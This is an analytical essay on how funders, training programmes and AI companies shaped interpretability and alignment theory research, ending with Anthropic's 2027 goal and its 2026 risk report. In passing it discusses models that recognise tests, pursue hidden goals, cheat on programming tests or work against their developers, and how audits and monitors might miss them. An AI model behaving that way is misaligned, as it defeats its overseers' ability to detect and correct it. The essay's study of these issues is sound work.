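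Places on training programs are now much scarcer than computing power. ARENA had 571 applications in 2026 for a course that 26 people finished. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers from 2,203 applications that summer. A beginner can still do the Mary and John exercise alone, but getting an expert to comment on it has become difficult.

### What funders and companies gained

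When a project needs almost no equipment, most of a grant can pay for the researcher's time. MATS scholars in the winter of 2023–24 received $4,800 a month, thousands of times the computing cost of a simple test of an attention head. A funder could therefore give many people small grants and stop supporting those who did badly. After that programme, 42 scholars asked the Long-Term Future Fund for money to continue their projects, and 30 received it.

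Funders also influenced the number of training places. MATS said its budget depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about its mentors, so a well-known interpretability researcher could help bring in money for trainees. But the largest training grants were not specifically for interpretability. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records about $318,000 for ARENA, and Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records about $1 million. Both grants came from Open Philanthropy's budget for building up the field. If we count a quarter of this money as interpretability funding, matching the subject's share of the taught weeks, the two grants add about $330,000 to philanthropic support for interpretability.

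Training programmes also give funders results they can count. MATS advertises that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in the field and that its fellows have produced more than 215 publications. These counts can overstate a programme's effect. Up to 37% of the scholars in the winter of 2023–24 said they would still have done alignment research if they had not joined MATS, with or without a mentor. Six ARENA participants in 2026 had full-time safety jobs arranged by the end of the course, but all six had received their offers before it began. Two others had entered hiring processes as a direct result of taking part, which is better evidence of ARENA's effect.

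The number of people trained would be just as high if interpretability did nothing for safety. A funder could still have a strategic reason to care about that number if the field was short of researchers and the people trained went on to do useful work on whatever turned out to matter.

Companies could hire people whose research they had already seen. Anthropic runs a session at the start of MATS where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and elsewhere propose projects, and fellows who take part often go on to work at those organisations. Arthur Conmy, for example, went through MATS, worked at Redwood and Google DeepMind, and is now at Anthropic, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, also joined Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and both men have returned to ARENA as speakers.

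### Whether newcomers moved on

The rush of 2023 did the field little harm if beginners used interpretability to learn how to run experiments and then moved to more urgent work. The skills should transfer, since choosing a measurable behaviour, setting up a control and changing one thing at a time are useful in most empirical safety research. One commenter on the critic's post defended interpretability as a source of endless puzzles for learning technical work, even if it proved useless otherwise.

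Some interpretability researchers do move into other work. Conmy now lists control and alignment training among his subjects as well as interpretability. Joseph Bloom, a former maintainer of TransformerLens whom Nanda mentored, heads model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, as MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* notes. His team ran the auditing game on models that hide their abilities. Others went into grantmaking. Max Nadeau, who previously did research on interpretability and robustness, is one of the programme officers at Coefficient Giving who mentor the junior grantmakers it now recruits through MATS.

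Surveys don't show how common such moves are. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes, fewer than half of the total, responded to a survey. Of these, 78% were working on alignment and only one was working on making AI more capable, which suggests that few respondents had left safety work. But the published summary doesn't separate people who began in interpretability from the rest, and successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, so the survey can't establish whether the surplus of people trained in interpretability moved to other safety work.

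### Whether small models teach lessons about large ones

Some discoveries in small models hold in larger ones. Researchers first described induction heads in models with only two layers, then found them in much larger Transformers. The basic experiment also works on larger models. Anthropic used the same kind of causal test as the beginner with GPT-2 small when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested.

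Specific circuits are less useful. The account of the Mary and John sentence explains why GPT-2 small predicts one name rather than the other, but not why those two names are the candidates. Even a two-layer model was difficult to explain fully. In one Redwood study, researchers revised their hypothesis four times before it accounted for 86% of the model's performance on the behaviour studied. Success on a small model is weak evidence that the same approach will work on a larger one, which has more parts that can interact.

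GPT-2 small is also too limited to show many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as recognising a test or planning to deceive its developers. Studying these requires larger models, and the training programmes have adjusted. Nanda's group at MATS now looks for problems that researchers can study on current models, and it reads the models' written reasoning when that works better than examining their internals. For early 2027, MATS offers each fellow $24,000 worth of computing, which is more than the $19,200 stipend for living expenses. These amounts apply to every kind of research at MATS, so they are not an estimate of what an interpretability project costs.

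## Why funders preferred it to agent foundations and other theory

Before foundations made grants for interpretability, much of the technical research on the dangers of AI came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to full-time research in 2013. MIRI mainly studied agent foundations, which had few of the practical attractions that helped interpretability spread. Agent foundations led to few conference papers, and beginners could not run quick experiments in it. How funders treated it therefore helps show how much those attractions mattered.

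### What agent foundations studies

Theories of rational choice usually place the agent outside the world it acts on. A chess program is roughly like this, since nothing that happens on the board can change the program. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and points out that they have to be larger than their environment. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world, where people can copy it or switch it off. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* says that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". For example, if a system has a million bits of memory and needs all of them to describe itself exactly, it has none left for anything else.

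One problem that follows is logical uncertainty. An agent with limited computing power needs probabilities for facts that it could deduce in principle but has no time to work out. Take the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰. Mathematics already settles whether it is a 7, so standard probability theory allows only the answers 0 and 1. No computer could find the digit, and a sensible bettor would say 1/10. Standard theory also requires that

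if A logically implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B)

An agent that obeyed this rule for every A and B would have to know every implication, which takes unlimited computation. A better theory has to give weaker rules that a limited reasoner can follow. In 2016 MIRI's researchers found one, called logical induction. It treats probabilities as the prices of bets and requires that no bettor with a practical amount of computing power can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

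This matters for safety because an AI system designing its own successor would have to decide whether to trust a program it cannot fully run in advance. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that covers situations the programmers never envisioned, where no test results exist. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical safety, summarised MIRI's argument in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). The argument is that people without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and that even a minor mistake in an advanced system is likely to be catastrophic. MIRI broadly accepted this summary.

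Supporters think experiments on current models cannot replace such a theory. Today's models may be too different from the systems supporters worry about, and by the time a system is dangerous enough to be a good test, it is too late for trial and error.

Some critics call agent foundations unrealistic because it has sometimes assumed unlimited computing power or a strict boundary between the agent and its world. That is a fair complaint about the older models, but research on embedded agency and logical uncertainty tries to drop those assumptions. A harder complaint to answer is that nobody has shown how to apply the results to neural networks, whose reasoning is learned in training rather than designed.

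### The 2016 review of MIRI

A mathematician can check a proof, but judging whether the theorem will help anyone build a safe machine takes someone who understands both the mathematics and the risks, and few people did in 2016. Experiments can also be irrelevant to safety, but any competent machine learning referee can tell whether one lie detector beats another on a stated task, which gives a grantmaker some evidence for judging the work.

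Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work "especially difficult to evaluate" and made an unusual effort to do so. MIRI chose five recent results, four of which it had written up. Four advisers (Christiano, Olah, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt), seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the written results. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to discuss it.

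They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research they might fund. The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

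MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would have too little time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a group has made progress, and that hurried reviewers dismiss 90% of good theory and 95% of bad theory. After a dismissive review, the funder's estimate should fall only to 49%. If reviewers of experiments dismiss 20% of good work and 80% of bad work, a dismissive review should lower the estimate to 20%.

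Besides finding agent foundations hard to assess, the advisers had a strategic reason to doubt it. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That reason has held up, since ten years later the most capable systems are all products of deep learning. Two of the advisers, Olah and Amodei, later became leading advocates of interpretability, but their views alone can't explain a consensus among all the advisers.

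Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. It turned down a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave anything at all partly because MIRI was likely to get less money from traditional sources than most other research Open Philanthropy could support. This argument favours theory over interpretability, which universities and companies were willing to pay for. But Open Philanthropy also warned that renewing the grant after two years would probably require one of several things, such as a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the work's relevance.

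### One trusted reviewer

The grant grew much sooner than that. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* explains that an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's research. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a small chance of producing extremely valuable results.

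| Year | Grant to MIRI | Main basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Technical reviews, and MIRI's earlier contributions |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | One trusted reviewer's praise |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Combined judgments of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | Combined judgments of the same committee |

Open Philanthropy recorded the committee's role in the grant pages for its 2019 and 2020 awards, which both describe much the same advantages and drawbacks as before. MIRI (2020) expected the foundation to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

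The four grants total $14.6 million, more than two and a half times the $5.5 million total for the eight grants specifically for interpretability. Some of the money went to MIRI's machine learning programme, workshops and summer fellowship rather than to agent foundations. Even so, the largest safety funder did not simply prefer interpretability to theory. For several years it gave large sums to theorists whose work it doubted, and it gave more when someone it trusted vouched for the mathematics.

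### Calls for proposals in 2021 and 2025

Nick Beckstead, who had led the 2016 investigation, and Asya Bergal ran Open Philanthropy's 2021 *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. It covered only projects working with deep learning systems, in four directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful AI. A theorist who wanted to explain how neural networks compute could perhaps have applied under interpretability, but the call did not cover work on logical uncertainty.

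The restriction followed from the call's scenario, in which developers build advanced AI from large neural networks. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a footnote that other approaches might work, including arguing from a system's internals or training setup that its goals would stay acceptable. It was also still funding much of MIRI's budget at the time. The call therefore shows what Open Philanthropy wanted from this particular programme, and the absence of agent foundations among the winners is not evidence of how many theorists wanted funding.

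In 2025, only one of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's call for about $40 million of research was explicitly theoretical. It covered why trained networks generalise well or badly and how likely they are to scheme. Open Philanthropy did not list it among its favourites, but did not set a high bar for funding it either. Agent foundations would have fitted best under conceptual research on AI risk or new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, both of which had a high bar. Every project also had to study language models or offer insights that might plausibly transfer to them.

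The foundation acknowledged one cause when it told applicants that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not rank what mattered most. In the same call, it argued that making superintelligent systems safe seemed to require fundamental research and a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. It compared AI with nuclear power plants and rockets, which people trust because engineers have validated theories of how they work.

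One of the eight favourites, using a model's internal structure to estimate how often it will do something very rare, was still close to theory. If a model misbehaves once in a billion answers, researchers would have to sample about three billion answers for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. A good theory might let them estimate the rate without that sampling, and they could check the theory on behaviour common enough to count. The foundation seems to have been keenest on theory whose results researchers could test.

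Staffing also mattered. *New roles on my team*, written to recruit for Open Philanthropy's technical safety work, mentions an opening for a specialist in a subfield such as interpretability or alignment theory, and says the foundation's giving in technical safety was far below where it should be. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* lists Jake Mendel, the officer behind the dozens of interpretability and theory grants, under interpretability and says he was previously a research scientist at Apollo Research. According to a comment on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, many of the people he funded would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. If one officer can bring in that many researchers, funders may previously have mistaken a shortage of people able to judge theory for a shortage of theorists.

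### Searching under the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, John Wentworth compared most AI safety research to the old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. He argued that this can happen even when researchers are honest. He imagined two newcomers with short grants. One takes on a hard problem, correctly sees after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for other work. The other takes on an easier problem and gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

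The effect builds up quickly. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and that each year 10% of the first group and 80% of the second get results. If funders renew only grants with results, after two years one person is still working on the hard problems and 64 are still working on the easy ones. This happens without the funders ever deciding that the easy problems matter more. Wentworth noted that the easy problems could still be the right ones, since this selection happens whether or not they are.

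This model doesn't fit the MIRI grants well, since Open Philanthropy more than doubled its yearly support while still doubting the work. It better fits the 2025 call, which set a high bar for moonshots and conceptual research. It also describes what happens to individuals on short grants, who, unlike MIRI, have no twenty-year record of writing about AI risk to protect them.

Even people who like the streetlight metaphor disagree about whether it applies to interpretability. Wentworth himself partly exempted the field. He considered about 90% of the work worthless, but he thought its culture was much closer to what he wanted from AI safety research, and that it might plausibly solve the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as seemed to be left. A harsher critic replied to similar defences that researchers look inside language models, which the critic did not regard as minds,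 for things people already understand. The critic thought the hard part was recognising ways of thinking that are new to humanity.

Theory can also suffer from the streetlight effect, where researchers work on what is easiest rather than what matters most. One opponent of agent foundations argued that it attracts newcomers because it is fun to speculate about, while experiments involve a lot of drudgery. A defender of experiments pointed out that important progress may not look like progress on the hard problem at the time. For example, many academics paid little attention to GPT-2 in 2019, but simply making language models larger turned out to be one of the main routes to more capable AI.

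### Ngo's case for feedback

In 2023, a year before Wentworth's article, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave the best-known defence of working where progress is easiest. He was replying to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the critic who had counted the interpretability projects at ARENA. Segerie had reviewed the proposed uses of interpretability and found most of them unconvincing. Ngo argued that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because people could not have listed the uses of electricity before they knew what it was, and Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its applications.

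Ngo thought alignment researchers worked backwards too much from the result they wanted and spent too little time finding lines of research that give useful feedback. He thought most machine learning researchers made the opposite mistake. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this was enough to recommend it.

Segerie answered that this would justify almost any basic research, so funders still have to compare the difficulties and dangers of each kind. That is a good reply to the examples of electricity and Galileo, which leave out all the research that led nowhere. It is weaker against the point about feedback, because researchers who find out quickly that they are wrong will waste less money.

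Another commenter objected that anyone who wants a principled understanding of deep learning should pursue one directly. The commenter's example was the neural tangent kernel, a theory of extremely wide networks. In such a network each weight barely moves during training, so with *w₀* as the starting weights and *w* as the trained ones,

output(*w*) ≈ output(*w₀*) + slope at *w₀* × (*w* − *w₀*)

Networks of this kind are simple enough for mathematicians to calculate what training will produce, but they never learn new features, such as a wheel detector. Comparing them with real networks may still be useful. If the theory explains 80% of what a real network does, interpretability researchers could concentrate on the other 20%, where the learned features must matter. They could also use the theory to tell which of their findings are surprising.

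Ngo doubted that such theories could explain why networks succeed in the real world, because older learning theory had been worse than useless for predicting it. He preferred theory that ties this success to properties of the world, such as symmetry. He also noted that interpretability had found some fundamental phenomena, including superposition and induction heads, by examining networks. Another participant gave the example of a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which learned to represent the board. Most theories of deep learning would not have predicted this.

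Ngo could cite the better record of discoveries, but his argument supports any research that gets feedback from real networks, including mathematical theory that makes testable predictions. It is a stronger argument against agent foundations than against theory in general.

### Timaeus and singular learning theory

Timaeus, the group that some people would not count as doing interpretability, does the kind of research that both sides of that exchange could support. It builds on singular learning theory, which studies how many settings of a network's weights do almost equally well. For a small error *ε*, roughly,

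volume of settings with error below *ε* ∝ *ε*^λ

With two weights *a* and *b* and an error of *a*² + *b*², the good settings fill a disc of area π*ε*, so λ is 1. If the error is only *a*², *b* can take any value and the good settings fill a strip of width 2√*ε*, so λ is 1/2. A lower λ means a simpler solution. Researchers can estimate λ during training to look for moments when the network's structure changes. Timaeus reported in its review of 2024 that it had verified key predictions of the theory and scaled the methods to models with billions of parameters.

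Timaeus got its first money from four individuals whom Manifund had given budgets to grant as they saw fit, rather than through a foundation's technical review. Manifund records that they gave $143,000 in August 2023. Two larger grants from Open Philanthropy followed in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus*. By then Timaeus had results on real models, which a machine learning referee could check.

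### The $160 million grant to Resolution

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team started Resolution, originally called Sequent. In the second week of July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

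The money is for theory and experiments together, with a lot of automation. In its launch announcement, Resolution described AI companies' safety research as mostly reactive, saying it produces methods that work but doesn't show when they will fail. Resolution wants reasons to expect in advance that a model will stay safe. One example is an asymptotic guarantee that, for any level of risk people choose, enough training would bring the chance of unsafe behaviour below it. Such a guarantee may not show how much training is enough, and Resolution does not expect to prove one for neural networks. It hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible.

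The grantee's list of interests includes agent foundations, alongside mechanism design under game theory. But the founders expect to use ideas from agent foundations mainly on top of existing language models. The grant is therefore good evidence that a funder will now pay for theory, but weaker evidence that it will pay for MIRI's kind of theory.

Automation may also make theory easier to judge. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 candidate results, of which 100 are right, and an experiment passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. That leaves 90 right and 180 wrong. Adding a theoretical check that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes leaves 81 right and 36 wrong, raising the share that is right from a third to 69%. Resolution argues that theory is useful for this reason, but warns that AI systems still lack the judgment to choose good definitions and that some of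 their mistakes will be very hard to catch.

Coefficient Giving explained briefly that it had "high conviction" in the grant and wanted to make a large bet from the start. The grant was for a new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, that was "scaling rigorous alignment research". Irving had helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind, and had been chief scientist at the UK institute. The decision took six weeks from the first conversation. The 2016 grant to MIRI, which followed all those reviews, was 320 times smaller.

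Funders seem to have relied partly on a known leader, where in 2016 they relied on outside reviewers. Coefficient Giving also took just 12 days to approve $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* acknowledges that much of the credit for the Resolution grant may belong to Irving, and assigns Timaeus only 20% in its calculation.

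Large grants are also convenient for funders. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its giving, and one very large grant takes far less staff time than a hundred small ones. Resolution gave "a larger single target for funding" as one reason to form a big organisation. For a foundation with plenty of money but few staff, theory done by a large organisation may now be easier to back than a series of interpretability grants worth a few hundred thousand dollars each.

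Governments have also begun to fund theory. UK AISI, the British institute where Irving worked, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and has since raised its funding to £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million and said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies. The project covers many kinds of alignment research, so only part of the money is for theory.

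### Whether funders rejected theory or could not judge it

Funders were open to theory, even when they doubted a particular research programme. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI for years, asked for a more principled theory in 2025, and under its new name made its largest technical safety grant to an organisation that emphasises theory. In 2016 it reasonably declined to expand its support for agent foundations further, partly because it thought deep learning might lead to powerful AI first.

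The difficulty of assessing theory explains more of the pattern. Support for MIRI rose when one qualified person praised its mathematics, and the 2025 list favoured subjects the evaluators knew. Theory grants also increased when the foundation had an officer who understood theory. This does not prove that the theory the foundation passed over was good. A funder that cannot tell good theory from bad has a sound reason to be careful, though it could also hire people who can, as Open Philanthropy eventually did.

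A lack of applicants doesn't explain the early years well. MIRI had room for several more researchers in 2016, and the 2021 call excluded most theorists from applying. More recently, the Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions and made its first 60 awards, so there was certainly demand for alignment funding, though it's unclear how much of it came from theorists.

Resolution says that too few experienced researchers are available to found new organisations, and that its own hiring may make this worse. MIRI's pessimism probably contributed to the shortage. A researcher it had once supported wrote in a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment* that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. Interpretability had no comparable setback in those years, and companies and training programmes were producing people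 in the field whom a foundation could fund.

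## What AI companies gained, and the dates their leaders set

A foundation has to find someone who can judge a research proposal, whereas an AI company can employ the researchers and see their work. A company may also want different things from the research than a foundation does, because it has products to sell, regulators to satisfy and staff to recruit. Some company leaders have publicly set dates for success in interpretability, and one of those dates is now close.

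### Three incentives and one company's history

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues counted AI companies' safety papers for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and also asked what the companies stood to gain from each kind of research. They considered three incentives: a better reputation, an easier time with regulators, and more useful products.

They expected interpretability to do little for a company's reputation with customers, most of whom would never notice progress in it. But they thought it should help with hiring, because technical recruits would notice and can recognise impressive work. Amodei seems to have had recruits in mind in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he called it an ideal time to join the field, made a special appeal to neuroscientists, and mentioned that Anthropic's interpretability team had vacancies.

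Regulation could encourage a company to work on interpretability or discourage it. Several governments were considering rules that would require explanations for automated decisions. A government might also forbid driverless cars to use pedestrians' demographic details when planning for a crash, and a company that could not see inside its model would struggle to prove that it complied. A company that expects such rules whatever it does has reason to get ahead in interpretability. But better tools might also bring the rules sooner, since lawmakers are more likely to demand an explanation once somebody can supply one, so a company that hopes to avoid the rules has some reason not to work on interpretability.

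Interpretability helped companies make their models more useful, though indirectly. A company that understands its models should find it easier to improve them, but nobody could predict which improvements would follow. Delaney and colleagues gave the example of Hyena, a neural network layer whose designers drew on research into induction heads.

Other kinds of safety research had quite different profiles:

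| Research | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Weak with customers, good with recruits | Helps compliance, may invite rules | Indirect, possibly large |
| Human feedback | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer prohibited answers | Large and direct |
| Deliberately flawed models | May alarm the public | May invite rules and lawsuits | Small |
| AI control | Little publicity, possibly awkward | No known effect | Allows riskier models to be of use |

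Human feedback had a much better business case than interpretability, but interpretability had no serious drawbacks for companies. A company that trains a deceptive model in order to study it may frighten people, and a court may later treat the resulting paper as proof that the company knew of a fault. A paper on control assumes that the company's own model might be working against the company. A paper about a model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge causes neither problem.

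Delaney and colleagues also suggested that the pattern might reflect Anthropic's particular values and history rather than general incentives, since Anthropic had written most of the companies' interpretability papers. Their analysis could not test this because it excluded values. They did not know how a wish to reduce risk would affect which research subjects a company chose, and they thought companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

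The history fits their alternative better, at least as an account of how the work began. Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google, then at OpenAI, and then at Anthropic, which he co-founded. All three companies had customers, regulators and recruits to think about, yet Anthropic produced most of the papers. The incentives better explain why the work has lasted. Delaney and colleagues found little that would make companies lose interest in it.

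### From a risky bet to a deadline

*Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, called mechanistic interpretability a big and risky bet. If Anthropic's other methods went well, it expected its models to pass even very hard tests. Passing could mean that alignment was easy, or that the models were only pretending to be aligned. Anthropic thought interpretability had the best chance of telling these apart, but set no date for doing so.

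OpenAI did set a date when it announced its Superalignment plan that July. It aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, by mid-2027. The team would build an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research, then run it on a very large scale, but it would first have to check that the system was trustworthy. People could never inspect all of the system's neurons themselves, so the plan was to use automated interpretability to search its internals for problems and other automated tests to search its behaviour. In one early experiment, which Delaney and colleagues credit to the team, GPT-4 wrote explanations of what individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 did.

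OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, announced that he would continue research on AI-assisted safety at Anthropic. OpenAI still had an interpretability team in 2025, but no team was responsible for meeting the four-year deadline announced in 2023.

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer run, he wanted a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find many kinds of fault, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He thought such scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models.

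Dario Amodei's "MRI for AI" had a later date than the 2027 goal. He expected it within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. People might therefore need the tools around the date of the 2027 goal, well before he expected them to be mature. He hoped to narrow the gap by getting more researchers into the field, and by using export controls on chips to gain a year or two that democracies could spend on interpretability.

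Amodei could point to some recent progress at Anthropic, which had traced how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers had found only a small number of these circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. He still felt that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way".

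### What would count as meeting the 2027 goal

Anyone testing Anthropic's goal must first decide what counts as a problem, how many problems are "most" of them, and how often a tool has to be right to be "reliable". The result depends heavily on these choices. Suppose an outside tester plants one fault in each of 100 models, leaves another 100 unchanged, and asks auditors to examine all 200 with interpretability tools. The results below are invented, since Anthropic gave no figures with its goal.

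| Planted fault | Models | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering users | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Cheating on programming tests | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Weakness to jailbreaks | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Hidden goal | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| **All faults** | **100** | **80** | **80%** |

The auditors found 80 of the 100 faults, so a company could announce that it had met the goal. A critic could reply that a tool is reliable for a kind of fault only if it catches at least 90% of cases, and that this tool does so for two of the four kinds, which is not most. The critic could also weight faults by the harm they might do. If a hidden goal counts 20 times as much as any other fault, the auditors found only 34% of the weighted total with the same tool.

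The tester should also repeat the exercise with auditors who can only talk to the models, as in AuditBench. If they find 78 of the 100 faults, interpretability contributed little to the 80 found with it.

False alarms make the target harder to hit. Suppose the auditors check a single model for 50 kinds of fault, of which it has two. They detect each real fault 80% of the time, and wrongly report a fault in 5% of the checks where there is none. On average they will report

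2 × 0.80 = 1.6 real faults and 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 imaginary ones

so most of their alarms are false. A model with no faults at all would still set off at least one alarm 92% of the time, if the errors are independent. A company that refused to release any model with an alarm would hardly ever release one, and a company that learned to wave the alarms through would soon wave through a real one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% changes the picture completely. About 87% of alarms would then be real, and a sound model would pass cleanly 78% of the time. "Reliably" therefore needs two numbers, and a high detection rate means little until the company states the other one.

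Planted faults have known answers, but the goal concerns faults that arise by themselves, and nobody knows how many of those a model has. Ecologists have a similar difficulty in counting fish in a lake, and their solution is to make two separate catches and see how much they overlap. For two methods of finding faults,

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

If interpretability finds 40 faults, behaviour tests find 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 50 and interpretability has found 80% of them. The estimate assumes that faults missed by one method are no more likely than others to be missed by the second, but both might easily miss a well-hidden goal. If the model has another 30 faults that neither method can detect, the true total is 80 and interpretability has found half.

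The date is also ambiguous. Strictly, "by 2027" means before the year begins, which leaves Anthropic less than four weeks, but it could generously be read as by the end of 2027.

### Where the goal stands in December 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most detailed public evidence of how far the company trusts its own checks. In it, Anthropic uses eight claims to argue that the risk of its models doing serious harm through misalignment is low. One claim is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely.

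Four arguments support that claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training the models received, and the alignment assessment of the finished models. Interpretability would mainly contribute to the assessment, since Anthropic's system cards use the models' internals as one check on it. Each argument alone supports only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

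The four together provide less assurance if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each one cuts the odds of severe hidden misalignment to a third of what they were. If the four are independent, together they cut the odds to 1/81 of the original. But if they all depend on the assumption that models seldom recognise tests, and that assumption is false, together they may reduce the odds very little. Among its limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also acknowledges that some misalignment may appear only in certain situations, and may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

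A tool could miss cases like that and still detect *most* problems. But people wanted interpretability in order to catch these cases, and Anthropic would have less reason to worry about them if it could reliably see them. On the published evidence, the goal looks within reach for faults that Anthropic already knows to look for, such as cheating on programming tests, but a long way off for hidden goals.

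Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). According to the same post, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The gap had nothing to do with interpretability, but it shows that a company can overrate a safeguard for a long time.

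METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

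Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

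Limited capability becomes a weaker reason for confidence with each new model. METR had relied on a similarly temporary reason that spring. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in use for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence is available only after release. Both reviews judged Anthropic's methods as a whole, not interpretability in particular. Still, a tool that met the 2027 goal would provide a reason for confidence that didn't depend on the model being weak or on nothing having gone wrong yet, and METR did not find such a reason.

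Amodei (2026) still treats interpretability as important in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

### Whether a public date binds a company

Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that many of its safety goals need people from different departments to work together, and that a public goal acts as a "forcing function" that gets them to do it. It believes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans for increasingly dangerous models, has already worked this way. On this view, a date is useful because missing it would be embarrassing. Staff who want more computing power for interpretability can point to what the chief executive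 promised.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of the roadmap's goals: launching some ambitious research projects, and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A company can nearly always meet goals like these on time by assigning enough people, but that can't guarantee that a scientific problem will be solved by 2027. Amodei's goal therefore carried a much greater risk of failure for Anthropic, which is a reason to read it as a real commitment.

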